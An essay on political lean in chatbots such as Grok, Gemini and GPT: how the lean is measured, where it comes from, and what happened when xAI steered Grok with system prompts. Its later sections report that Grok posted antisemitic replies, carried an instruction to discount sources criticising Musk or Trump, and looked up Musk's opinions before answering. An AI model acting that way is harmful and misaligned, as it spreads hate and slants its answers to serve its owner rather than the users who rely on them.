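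Some tests compare a model with a quiz's zero point or with the spread of public opinion. Stray and colleagues make the more basic complaint that nobody has argued that either is neutral. An owner who moves his model to zero on such a test has met a standard that the people who use the test have not defended.

### Balance on average and balance within an answer

The Post's results show why an owner also has to say what he is balancing. According to the figures Mediaite reported, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same net lean, each giving left-only answers 7 percentage points more often than right-only ones. But 73% of Grok's answers were one-sided, compared with 7% of Gemini's.

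Subtracting one side's share of one-sided answers from the other's shows whether they cancel out over a whole set of questions. Adding the two shares shows how often a person who asks one question hears only one side. Someone who asked Gemini three random questions from the Post's list would have about an 80% chance of getting both sides every time. With Grok, the chance is under 2%. Musk's reply that "Grok is balanced" fairly describes the average of Grok's answers, but not the individual answers.

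Such an average also depends heavily on which questions go into it. If the Post asked 30 questions, double-counting the ten to which Grok gave a right-only answer would place Grok 20 points to the right, even though its answers had not changed. Gemini would still be within ten points of zero, because only two of its answers were one-sided.

Cancellation therefore suits an owner who cares about a few topics, because he can have the model take his side on those, leave it leaning the other way elsewhere, and report an average near zero. The Decoder notes that Grok's right-only position on trans rights matches Musk's public stance, and suspects deliberate intervention on at least some topics. The match doesn't prove intervention, though a model can have a low net lean even if its owner intervened.

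Stray and colleagues found the same pattern using a different measure, reader approval. They took 20 contested American issues and collected five models' answers to questions people had posted on Reddit. They also had GPT-5.4 write an answer arguing for each side, and a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side. Participants stated their position on an issue, read one answer without knowing which model wrote it, and rated their approval of it.

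The study defines the most neutral answer in two steps. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the average approval, from 0 to 1, that an answer gets from the two sides of an issue. The first step removes any answer if another one does better with one side and no worse with the other. The second step selects the remaining answer with the smallest gap between *s*₁ and *s*₂. Without the first step, an answer that both sides dislike equally would count as neutral. The table gives each answer's average approval over all 20 issues, and the share of issues on which it was the most neutral of the eight.

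| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Gap | Most neutral answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1, normal answer | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0% of issues |
| Gemini 3 Flash, normal answer | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.07 | 15% |
| GPT-5.4, normal answer | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 15% |
| GPT-5.4, told to give both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 60% |

Grok and the balanced answer have the same average gap, but Grok was never the most neutral answer on any issue. Liberals liked its answers on abortion and universal basic income more than conservatives did, and the reverse was true on deportation and taxing the wealthy. Both sides approved of Grok's answers less than the balanced ones.

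A defender of Grok could reply that anyone who judges each question on its merits will agree with the left on some and the right on others. Many of the participants did that, so a mixture of positions isn't in itself a sign of bias. But a person with a mixture of firm opinions is still not a neutral source on any of those questions. A defender who claims that Grok picks the correct side each time needs evidence on each question, and the average of Grok's positions is irrelevant to that claim.

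Kelly's reviewer imagines a referee who makes the same wrong call against both teams equally often, and thinks this referee is incompetent but not biased. Grok is more like a referee who favours the home team on fouls and the visitors on out-of-bounds calls. The two teams may benefit equally overall, but Kelly considers symmetry, or treating like cases alike, important, and this referee treats the teams differently on both types of call.

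### Where truth and balance conflict

If the evidence on a question favours one side, a model that moves to the political middle becomes less accurate. Hall gives an extreme case from February 2024, when someone asked Gemini whether Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more. Gemini replied that both were bad and that it was up to each person to decide. Google quickly fixed that answer, but any rule that a model must always present two sides will lead to more answers like it.

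Some researchers have asked whether training a model to be truthful also pushes it to the left. The best-known experiment is by Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They worked with reward models, which score possible answers so that a chatbot can learn which to prefer during fine-tuning. They trained theirs to score true statements above false ones, using four datasets on subjects such as school science and everyday facts, after removing the little political content they could find. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements on the same topic, one left-leaning and one right-leaning.

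In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and training material, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and larger models usually leaned further left. The preference for the left was especially strong on labour unions, but on taxes and the death penalty the reward models preferred the right-leaning statements. These differences don't fit well with the idea that the left is correct more often. School science can't show whether unions are good or executions are just, so the models had probably learned some association between kinds of statement rather than the correct political view.

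Fulay and colleagues checked whether wording caused the lean, for example if false statements and right-wing ones both used "not" more often. Wording seemed to explain the lean for only one of the four collections, and they left the cause open. Their reward models were small, and an older OpenAI model wrote the political statements, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about chatbots in 2026. But the experiment does show that an owner can't assume training for truth will also produce political balance.

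Moving a model away from the left doesn't guarantee accuracy either. News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports a study by Forum AI, which asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of all answers about elections contained a factual error, compared with nearly 52% of Grok's. Grok's biased answers mostly favoured the right, and the other three chatbots' favoured the left. With only four chatbots, the tilt and the errors could easily have separate causes. Still, the result doesn't fit the expectation that a model becomes more truthful as it loses its left lean.

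Most political disputes also involve values, and facts alone don't settle what the middle position is on those. Hall said that with most political questions you take the facts and then "add your values on top of them", as quoted in The Western Journal's *Washington Post Investigates AI Bias, Finds Every Major Chatbot Is Liberal*. For example, whether to tax carbon depends partly on whether the climate is changing, which is a factual question, but also on how much people today should give up for people in the future. Climate measurements can't determine the moderate answer to that second question.

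An owner who appeals to truth can therefore correct a false statement about warming, whichever side that helps, but can't use the same appeal to justify making his model more favourable or more hostile to a carbon tax. Hall wants models to set out the main perspectives and trade-offs on questions of value, and to state the conclusion plainly where the evidence is overwhelming. That seems right, but he admits that deciding which questions are settled is enormously difficult. Whoever decides this has a lot of influence over the model's politics, and at a private company that is ultimately the owner.

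### Why an owner's own impression is a poor test

Psychologists have good evidence that an owner should not rely on his own sense of bias in place of a formal baseline. In September 1982 Lebanese militiamen massacred civilians in two refugee camps in Beirut, and people argued bitterly over how far Israel was responsible. Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985), in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, showed 36 minutes of American television news about the massacre to 144 Stanford students: 68 who were pro-Israeli, 27 who were pro-Arab and 49 who had mixed or neutral feelings.

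The students rated the coverage from 1, strongly biased against Israel, to 9, strongly biased in its favour, with 5 as fair. The pro-Israeli students gave it 2.9 on average and the pro-Arab students 6.7, so each group thought the same programmes favoured the other side. Researchers now call this the hostile media effect.

The two groups disagreed partly about what fair coverage would be. Someone who is sure that nearly all the evidence supports one side will see an even-handed report as distorted. The groups also disagreed about what they had just watched. The pro-Israeli students estimated that 57% of the references to Israel were unfavourable, while the pro-Arab students estimated 26%.

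The neutral students rated the coverage 3.8, which suggests how a partisan's corrections would look to neutral viewers. A pro-Israeli editor who changed the programmes until they seemed fair to him would raise his own rating from 2.9 to 5. If the neutral viewers' rating rose by the same amount, it would reach 5.9, which is on Israel's side of fair. A pro-Arab editor using the same method would stop when neutral viewers rated the programmes 2.1, and both editors could sincerely say they had removed a bias.

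Knowing more about the subject doesn't seem to help. In both partisan groups, the students who considered themselves better informed saw more bias. The effect depends on strong feelings, since Vallone and colleagues found no such general tendency when they tested lukewarm supporters of Carter and Reagan after the 1980 election. But an owner who steers a model because its politics anger him probably has strong feelings.

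Showing an owner both sides may not help much. Vallone and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies, which gave mixed results on whether it deters murder. Each group accepted the study that supported its view, found faults in the other study, and came away more convinced than before.

Kelly adds in his book that our views about a topic influence which sources we consider biased about it, and he thinks this influence is rational as well as psychological. Someone who has good grounds for a belief also has grounds to distrust a source that keeps contradicting it. An owner who is certain that immigration is harmful may therefore be reasoning consistently when he calls a two-sided answer biased. His opponent can do the same from the opposite belief, so consistency alone gives a third person no reason to adopt either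 one's baseline.

In Hall's ratings from late summer 2025, even Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five models, so conservatives are not the only ones who perceive a left lean. But partisanship changes how large the slant seems, so an owner gets better evidence from people who disagree with one another than from himself or his supporters. With their ratings, he can at least avoid mistaking his own position for the centre.

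### If neutrality is impossible

Another reason Fisher and colleagues think no model can be completely neutral is that even one that is neutral on average can be biased in a particular answer. An owner can therefore claim only that his model is closer to neutral than before, so it matters what counts as closer.

They list eight ways to approximate neutrality. In a single answer, a model can:

- refuse the question
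- give related information without answering directly
- present all reasonable views
- label its answer as biased

A company can design the whole model to treat all users alike or to reflect each user's politics, or it can publish the model's lean. The eighth way is to have models with different leans.

Of the eight definitions of balance, only variety gives an owner a reason to push a model towards one side on purpose, and then only if people know which way each model leans. An owner who instead wants his model to present all reasonable views would add whatever conservative or progressive arguments are missing, and he wouldn't need to know the model's net lean to do it.

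These methods also have drawbacks. A refusal leaves the user without help, and presenting every view can make a weak one look respectable. Someone also has to decide which views are reasonable. Ceron and colleagues warn that giving all opinions equal room could extend to defenses of Nazism and so violate constitutions or human rights. Hall told Harrison that neutral answers may also reinforce the status quo, which is a kind of slant.

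Not everyone accepts a two-sided answer as fair, either. On abortion, Stray and colleagues found that conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side. One participant objected to a balanced answer on school vouchers because "there are not two sides". Over all 20 issues, though, the loss was under 10% for both liberals and conservatives, which is small for an answer that their opponents also accept.

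Which model is closer to neutral also depends on the measure. Grok is closer than Gemini on the average gap in approval, but much further away on the share of one-sided answers. An owner who chooses the measure after seeing the results can probably find one that shows an improvement. A fall in the share of one-sided answers is better evidence than a fall in the net lean, because a model can't achieve it by becoming more slanted in the other direction.

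Fisher and colleagues' own test suggests this kind of improvement is feasible. GPT-4o presented several viewpoints in 99.3% of its answers to questions of political opinion, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so in about 21%. GPT-4o also did the labelling, and human checkers agreed with its labels only 75% of the time, so the exact figures are doubtful. But with room to write at length, most of the models gave more than one side on questions of opinion.

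## Where the lean comes from

The third premise of the rebalancing argument is that mainstream models lean left because of someone's choices. There are three main explanations for the lean, and each may be partly true. The internet may hold more left-wing than right-wing text, fine-tuning may reward kind or cautious answers that tend to sound left-wing, and developers may have wanted left-leaning models. Only the last fits Musk's charge that OpenAI's programmers trained ChatGPT to lie.

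### The balance of text online

In the July 2025 complaint that Social Media Today reported, Musk blamed the lean on a "vast mountain" of left-wing nonsense online and added, "The right doesn't write very much!"

The labels that Ceron and colleagues gave to samples of training text (left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral) make it possible to check this.

| Training material | Left | Right | Left documents per right document |
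|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, main text | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| OLMo 3, later and more filtered text | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Falcon 2, main text | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Pythia, main text | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| OLMo 3, sample conversations | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| OLMo 3, answer pairs | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Musk is right about the direction of the lean but exaggerates its size, since the ratio in the main text is about two to one. The true ratio may be higher, because in a trial on news articles the labelling method identified 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. His complaint that there is little in the middle is harder to check, because the neutral label covers both centrist documents and those with no political content.

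Ceron and colleagues then tested whether the models' views match their training documents. They took 239 policy statements from European voting-advice websites and collected 2,160 answers per statement from every model, varying the wording. They sorted the statements into eight issues, such as welfare and migration, and compared each model's support on each issue with the support in its training documents. The correlation averaged 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. Both the documents and the models took their weakest positions on law and order.

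This is good evidence of a link, but it doesn't prove that the text caused the views. Nobody retrained a model on different text to see whether its answers changed. The main text collections are also so similar (their average correlation is 0.96) that a model would probably match a collection it had never been trained on.

People disagree about why the text leans left. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that news, academic writing and social media skew liberal, and that expert consensus often agrees with progressive views. Lee (2025) argues in *Elon Musk's Chatbot Can Be 'Non-Woke' Or Truthful, Not Both* that the lean reflects the truth, much as Krugman does. But some of the clearest left-wing positions that Ceron and colleagues found were on welfare, which facts alone can't settle.

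Ceron and colleagues chose models whose training collections barely overlap and found the same overall political direction in all of them. Developers select the training text, so they could in principle have introduced the lean. But different teams using different filters would be more likely to produce models with similar politics if the lean was already in the material they drew on.

### Before and after fine-tuning

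Researchers can separate the effect of the training text from that of fine-tuning by testing base models, which have been trained on the text but not fine-tuned. Rozado's *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) tested 24 chatbots, along with base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. Unlike the chatbots, the base models scored near the centre, about where random answers land.

Rozado called this result "suggestive but ultimately inconclusive". Base models continue documents instead of answering questions, so their replies to a quiz are often incoherent or contradictory. He cautioned that a base model might already have a left lean that shows only after fine-tuning has taught it to answer properly. In that case, even politically neutral fine-tuning would appear to create the lean.

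Later studies tried to avoid the problem. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), Rozado had the models write freely. He compared their vocabulary with that of Democrats and Republicans in Congress, had another model judge the politics of the models' policy proposals, and measured the models' tone towards 290 public figures. With all three methods, he found a left lean in the base models that was much milder than in the chatbots. He warned, however, that incoherent writing could make a lean look weaker than it is.

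*Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) tested models with the Political Compass and with questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey. Fine-tuned versions of Llama, Falcon and Mistral all scored further left than their base versions. The base models averaged around zero, but their scores were unstable. One Llama model scored moderately left when the researchers asked for its "opinion" on a statement and strongly right when they asked it to "please respond".

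The best evidence that fine-tuning matters comes from Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*. They gave questions from a large survey of American voters to the base and fine-tuned versions of three models, five times in each of two answer orders. On the 2022 questions, strong Democrats average about −3 and strong Republicans about +4. All three fine-tuned models scored near −2.75. Fine-tuning had moved Qwen 2.5 to the left by 3.4 points, Falcon 3 by 2.9 and Llama 3.1 by 1.0. The base versions mostly kept their answers when the order of the options changed, so they weren't choosing at random. The researchers dropped a fourth base model, which always picked whichever option came first.

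Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning introduces the lean or greatly amplifies it, whereas Ceron and colleagues think the training text has largely established it before then. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a correlation shows whether a model takes the same side as its training text across issues, but not how strongly. The base version of OLMo 3 took only weak positions, yet these correlated with its main training text at 0.92. The text could therefore set the direction of the lean, and fine-tuning could make it strong enough for users to notice. Llama 3.1 fits this account because its base version already scored −1.73 on the 2022 questions, but Qwen and Falcon fit it less well because their base versions started near the centre.

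### What fine-tuning might reward

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can't show which part of the process shifts its politics. One possible cause is the fine-tuning data. OLMo 3's sample conversations contain over six left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, a far greater imbalance than in its main training text.

Another explanation involves the people who rate answers. Debevc and colleagues say the dominant explanation is that raters pass on Western liberal values. Raters could contribute to the lean without thinking about politics. According to eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025), which summarises New York Times reporting, researchers partly blame training methods that encourage "kind and fair" responses. For example, a model that learns to be gentle with someone who has lost a job might also become more favourable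 to unemployment benefits. Rozado similarly suggested in 2024 that models might extend ordinary cultural norms to political questions.

Fulay and colleagues trained models for truth and got a left lean, which makes this kind of spillover more plausible. A developer with no political aim could follow a similar procedure and still get a lean.

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) goes further and treats the lean as unavoidable once developers align a model, which means training it to meet standards of good conduct. That claim is too strong, because Faulborn and colleagues found GPT-4 fairly close to the centre, and Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides almost every time in the Washington Post's test. Developers can also change a model's politics at little cost. Rozado moved GPT-3.5 to the right by fine-tuning it on 31,848 pieces of text, including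 articles from conservative magazines and passages by the economist Thomas Sowell.

Larger models may also lean more, even when the aim of their training is the same. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) found that large versions of Qwen and Llama were more biased in their tone towards politicians than small versions. The researchers assume that the models in each family learned from similar text. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* also reports a stronger left lean in larger models. But Faulborn and colleagues found that size had little effect, and Aldahoul and colleagues found the reverse in one family. When they had models vote on bills from Congress, the small version of Llama 3.1 agreed more with Democrats and the large one with Republicans. The near-centre scores that Debevc and colleagues warn about in the smallest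 models would make a lean seem to grow with size.

### Do models take after their makers?

If developers' politics produced the lean, models from different countries and companies should differ accordingly. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, tested this in the six official UN languages with 19 models and 3,991 political figures. Without mentioning politics, they asked each model to describe a figure. Then, in a new conversation, they had the same model read the description and rate how favourably its writer saw that person.

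The ratings varied by region. Western models rated figures associated with human rights, equality and minority groups more favourably than models from Arab countries did. American models working in English rated Hong Kong's opposition politicians much higher than Chinese models working in Chinese did. The Chinese models gave higher ratings to many Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders.

Among American models, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to figures with progressive values, while xAI's Grok was relatively favourable to figures associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic resembled Grok, and Meta's resembled Gemini. The contrast between Gemini and Grok seems to support the study's title, but if models copied their makers' views, there should also have been a clear gap between Musk's model and OpenAI's.

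Buyl and colleagues say they did not try to identify causes, because most companies disclose too little about how they build their models. A Chinese company may select different text, hire different raters or obey different laws, and only some of these are attempts to give a model political views. In *It's the humans, not the data*, Bladon (2026) traces geopolitical bias to the training done after a model has learned from its main body of text, which would narrow the possible causes. But loyalty to a country differs from a left lean on taxes, so the finding may not apply to both.

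The similarity between companies is harder to explain by deliberate choice. Every model that Aldahoul and colleagues compared with American voters scored on the Democratic side, including Grok, although Grok models were on average the most conservative. If the lean were deliberate, rival developers in several countries, including Musk, would all have had to make the same decision. Rozado considered whether other companies had copied the lean by training on text that ChatGPT wrote, but doubted that this could account for every model he tested. He also warned against reading his results as evidence that companies deliberately inject political preferences.

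### Google's image generator

Developers do sometimes intervene on purpose, and the clearest case is from February 2024. Google had adjusted Gemini so that a request to draw a lawyer, for instance, would not always produce a white man. Gemini applied the adjustment to historical images too, and users received pictures of female popes and Black Nazis. Google apologised. Lee writes that Musk and others on the right took the episode as proof that Silicon Valley was building its ideology into AI. The United States order against "woke AI" later cited the episode.

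The episode shows that a large company was willing to change a model's output for a social purpose, and that it released the change without noticing an absurd result. Critics who suspect developers of interfering can fairly point to it. But it is weak evidence of how Gemini came to answer policy questions as it does, because the change affected who appeared in pictures, and nothing in Lee's account suggests that Google gave Gemini a position on taxes or abortion.

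Gemini's text did lean left in that period. In 2025, Rozado ranked 20 chatbots by bias, and two versions of Gemini 1.5 were the most biased. But most of the other chatbots also leaned left without any comparable scandal, so the lean in Gemini's text doesn't need an explanation specific to Google, though a critic could argue that the same attitudes at the company produced both the pictures and the text.

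The case is also awkward for defenders of rebalancing, because Google was trying to correct what it saw as its model's lean towards white men. The aim was reasonable for a picture of a lawyer, but the correction also affected requests where it made the output false. An owner who pushes a chatbot to the right on immigration similarly risks making its answers false on questions he hasn't thought about.

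### Why intention matters

None of these studies found a developer choosing left-wing answers on policy. The lean more likely came from writers, raters and engineers who mostly had other aims. If so, it was largely accidental, whereas an owner who decides what his model should conclude about immigration is steering it deliberately. On his own, he can target the topics that matter to him and change the answers again when his interests change. Nobody can do that with an accidental lean, because it follows broad patterns in text and ratings.

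Correcting an unintended lean can still be right, since a biased answer can mislead someone whether or not anyone intended it, and engineers routinely fix unintended faults. But the owner can't justify his correction as undoing what somebody else imposed. He has to show that the new answers are better, by a baseline he can defend to people who don't share his politics. How he makes the correction also matters, because the short instruction that Westwood, Grimmer and Hall tested suggests that an owner can reduce a lean without supplying opinions of his own.

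The case for undoing the lean would be stronger if developers had chosen it. Suppose a company had told its raters to prefer liberal answers on abortion. A new owner could reasonably call it a repair to delete that rule and retrain the model, but not to add a rule preferring conservative answers. Even a true repair might not make the model neutral, since removing Google's adjustment would presumably bring back the white male lawyers.

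Owners can still reply that leaving a known lean in place is a choice. This argument has become stronger since Rozado and others began publishing measurements of the lean, because a company that releases a model now can't defend itself by blaming training data from the internet.

The reply is right that an owner is responsible for a lean he leaves in place, but that doesn't determine what he should do. He could publish the lean, train the model to give both sides, or push the model the other way, and any of these would end his inaction. The same reasoning applies to leans he likes, so xAI is as responsible for Grok's right-only answers in the Post's test as OpenAI is for GPT-5.5's left-only ones.

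## What xAI's changes did to Grok's answers

Grok is the best-documented case of counter-steering. Musk complained about its answers publicly on X, xAI published many of the instructions it wrote in response, and journalists tested the results. This evidence mainly concerns the fourth premise of the rebalancing argument, that steering a model back makes it neutral.

Grok may not have needed much rebalancing. Axios' *Musk's "based" Grok 3 takes the middle of the road* (2025) tested the version that xAI released that February and found its answers moderate. Asked whether white Americans are oppressed, Grok answered "Broadly, no", but added that some groups, such as poor whites, face real struggles. A few questions from one outlet can't establish where a model stands politically. Still, Lee recalls users on X complaining that the same version seemed more "woke" as it became more capable, so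 whether Grok 3 needed correcting depended on who was judging it.

### The July 2025 instructions

The complaint that led to the summer's changes was about a factual claim. In June 2025 a user on X called Grok too progressive for writing that violence by right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly". Several studies support that claim, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right*. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it.

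On 21 June he also asked X users for statements to use as new training material, which were to be "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". The replies that Czopek checked included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Covid vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. An owner who asks his followers for truths the mainstream has neglected will get some, but he will also get his followers' false beliefs.

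Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI changed Grok's published system prompt, telling Grok to find sources representing all parties, to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. In an earlier prompt, xAI had only warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. In *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI's capabilities and dangers, said the new wording was more aggressive.

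The instructions had a political slant, although they named no party, called for evidence and required a range of sources. They singled out the media for distrust, and people mostly use "politically incorrect" for claims that offend the left.

### The antisemitic posts and xAI's explanation

On 8 July Grok began posting antisemitic remarks on X. In reply to a troll account with a Jewish surname, it wrote that people with such names kept appearing in extreme left-wing activism. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with "this problem", Grok named Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler". xAI switched off Grok's replies that evening and deleted posts. The next day Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

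xAI apologised at the end of the week and blamed an accident. According to the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update late on 7 July had added some discarded instructions to the ones Grok was using, and they stayed in place for 16 hours. After experiments, xAI identified three lines as the cause. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. When someone posted something hateful, Grok therefore continued in the same spirit.

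This explanation is plausible, but outsiders couldn't confirm it. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, first suspected the lines about media bias and political incorrectness in xAI's published prompts. He later noted that the wording xAI blamed had never appeared in those prompts. He also passed on programmer Ian Bicking's objection that a small prompt change doesn't make other companies' models praise Nazis. If so, the model itself must have had weaker safeguards, even if the prompt set off the posts. xAI, however, said the fault was independent of the underlying model.

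An accident is weaker evidence against counter-steering than a deliberate change. But somebody at xAI had once written the discarded lines, and their purpose is fairly clear. A copy of the full statement on the Dutch website *Groks instructies* includes a line calling Grok "maximally based", internet slang for expressing unpopular opinions without apology. Another line told Grok to stick to its core beliefs of "truth-seeking and neutrality", so Grok had an explicit instruction to be neutral while it was praising Hitler.

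The lines described a manner of answering that had no natural limit, and none of them mentioned Jews, Hitler or any policy. The damage extended beyond American politics. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reports that Grok made offensive comments about Polish politicians and insulted Turkey's president, after which Turkey blocked some of its content.

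xAI deleted the discarded lines and revised the published ones. The new version, which The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* quotes, still allowed politically incorrect claims but required empirical evidence instead of anecdotes. It also told Grok to assume bias in the views of X users as well as the media. This was a real improvement, because the earlier wording had warned Grok about newspapers but not about the people it was arguing with.

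### The New York Times test

The antisemitic posts lasted less than a day. To find out how xAI's changes affected Grok's ordinary political answers, the New York Times asked it 41 questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago. The Times's reporters used Grok's programming interface to recreate older versions with the system prompts xAI had used at different times. They asked the questions repeatedly and examined thousands of answers.

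The table combines the main changes in xAI's instructions with the results described in The Decoder and in heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*.

| Version in 2025 | What xAI had changed | What the Times found |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | Grok should not defer automatically to mainstream authority or media | Grok would not say whether the left or right had been more violent since 2016 |
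| 6 July | Media viewpoints are biased, and politically incorrect claims are allowed | Grok associated the left with more violent incidents |
| Just after the antisemitic posts | xAI temporarily withdrew the July instructions | Answers moved sharply to the left |
| 11 July | Grok should be more independent and not trust the mainstream media blindly | More than half of the answers had moved to the right, and about a third to the left |

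The answers that had moved right by 11 July were mostly about government and the economy, while those that had moved left were mostly about social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times passage that FlowingData quotes. Of the 41 answers, at least 21 moved right and about 14 moved left, so at most about six did not move.

On 15 July xAI partly reversed its changes by restoring an earlier prompt, which again allowed politically incorrect answers. xAI had thus given Grok at least four different sets of political instructions in ten days.

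A move to the right can make a model less neutral, as Grok's answers to the question about violence show. In May, Grok took no side, declining to give a verdict "without neutral statistics". By 6 July it said that data since 2016 suggested the left was associated with more violent incidents. This doesn't strictly contradict the earlier claim that right-wing violence is deadlier, since counts of incidents and deaths can give different results, but a neutral answer would have reported both.

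On 8 July Grok said that the number of genders was "potentially infinite", but by 11 July it dismissed that idea as "subjective fluff" and said that science recognises two. The first answer dates from around the time xAI withdrew its instructions and Grok moved left, so comparing the two answers probably exaggerates how far xAI had moved Grok since May. The gender question was also an exception to the division between economic and social questions, because Grok moved right on it while moving left on most other social issues.

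Recreating the prompts was a good way to isolate their effect, since the reporters could put the same questions to each version. But they sent the survey questions directly to the model, without the hostile conversations on X that xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts, so the test probably understates how much Grok's public answers varied. The published shares also measure how many answers moved in each direction but not how far, so they can't show whether Grok ended up nearer to the centre overall.

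The Times gave the same questions to a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses, which does not have the political instructions. Its answers were much more neutral than those of Grok on X, and similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. The Decoder concludes that deliberate editorial choices caused the public version's slant.

The comparison shows that the instructions, and not the underlying model, produced the public version's slant. Supporters of rebalancing could reasonably object that ChatGPT and Gemini lean left, so Grok's resemblance to them without those instructions doesn't prove it is neutral. But xAI was willing to sell Grok without the correction. This may simply be because businesses prefer to write their own instructions, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the uncorrected model was too biased to use.

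### Whether the target was Musk's own opinion

A model can move right because its owner wants it at the centre or because he wants it to agree with him. On many questions the two aims would lead to the same change, since Musk's views are to the right of most chatbots' answers. They would lead to different answers on questions where his opinions are unusual.

One such question was about the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Grok had answered "misinformation and disinformation", which Musk called an "idiotic response", according to eWeek. WUSF (2025), a Florida public radio station, reported that he promised to "fix that by morning". The next day Grok's answer was low fertility rates, a subject Musk often raises.

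Musk had some reason to object to the first answer. Many people would not rank misinformation above war or economic decline, and the worry is more common on the left. But the new answer, low fertility, is Musk's own favourite and just as one-sided, not a midpoint between the left's worries and the right's. A company that wanted balance could have had Grok list several threats and who considers each most serious.

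The timing is suggestive, but nobody has shown that an employee wrote "low fertility" into the instructions. The same model can give different answers to the same question, and a general change to the prompt could have altered this answer. Heise online found other cases in the Times's examples where Grok seemed to adopt Musk's wording soon after he promised a fix. Several such matches are harder to explain as coincidence than one.

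Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July, provided a possible explanation that didn't require anyone to dictate answers. Users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before giving its own. Willison reports in *Grok* (2025) that he reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked the model which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and told it to answer in one word. Its visible reasoning showed that it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and commented that his stance could provide context. It then answered "Israel".

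Other users found that Grok 4 searched for Musk's views on abortion and immigration. The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025) noted that the model ran no such search when asked about the best type of mango. In another user's test, Grok 4 wrote in its reasoning that alignment with Musk's view "is considered", according to Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* (2025).

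Willison thought the behaviour was probably unintended. He read the system prompt, which Grok readily repeated, and found no mention of Musk's opinions. His best guess was that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, so a request for its opinion led it to search for Musk's. Changing "who do you support" to "who should one support" produced a long answer with a table of arguments from each side. One user reported that Grok instead searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". A secret instruction to copy Musk would probably have produced more consistent results. eWeek reports that a July update included an instruction to give extra weight to Musk's posts, but the prompt Willison read contains no such line.

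xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. It said that Grok, having no opinion of its own, had searched for what xAI or Musk might have said in order to "align itself with the company". The company called this undesirable and added an instruction, quoted by Willison, that answers must come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. It also said that it was working on a fix to the model itself.

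This response counts in xAI's favour, because a company that wanted its model to repeat Musk's opinions had no reason to publish an instruction against it. But the episode also shows that an owner can influence a model without meaning to. Musk often posts about politics on X, which he owns and Grok searches, so someone who asked Grok 4 for its view could receive his, whether or not anyone planned it.

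An incident from February 2025 is harder to describe as a correction of political lean. Users found that Grok had been instructed to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and said that the company removed the line once users pointed it out. He also said that Musk had not been involved, which may well be true. But if an employee thought that protecting the owner's reputation "would help", as Babuschkin put it, then an owner doesn't have to order every change that favours him. Lee quotes an xAI worker who told Business Insider that the general idea seemed to be to train "the MAGA version of ChatGPT". One worker's impression doesn't establish company policy, but people tend to act on such impressions.

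The Decoder noticed that Grok's answer on trans rights in the Post's test matched Musk's stance, but this is weaker evidence. Musk shares many positions with American conservatives, so the answers of a model that moved right for any reason would often match his views. Grok was also trained partly on posts from X, which could have made its answers on this topic lean right without a specific instruction. A better test would compare Grok's answers with Musk's views on issues where he disagrees with most conservatives, or before and after he changed his mind.

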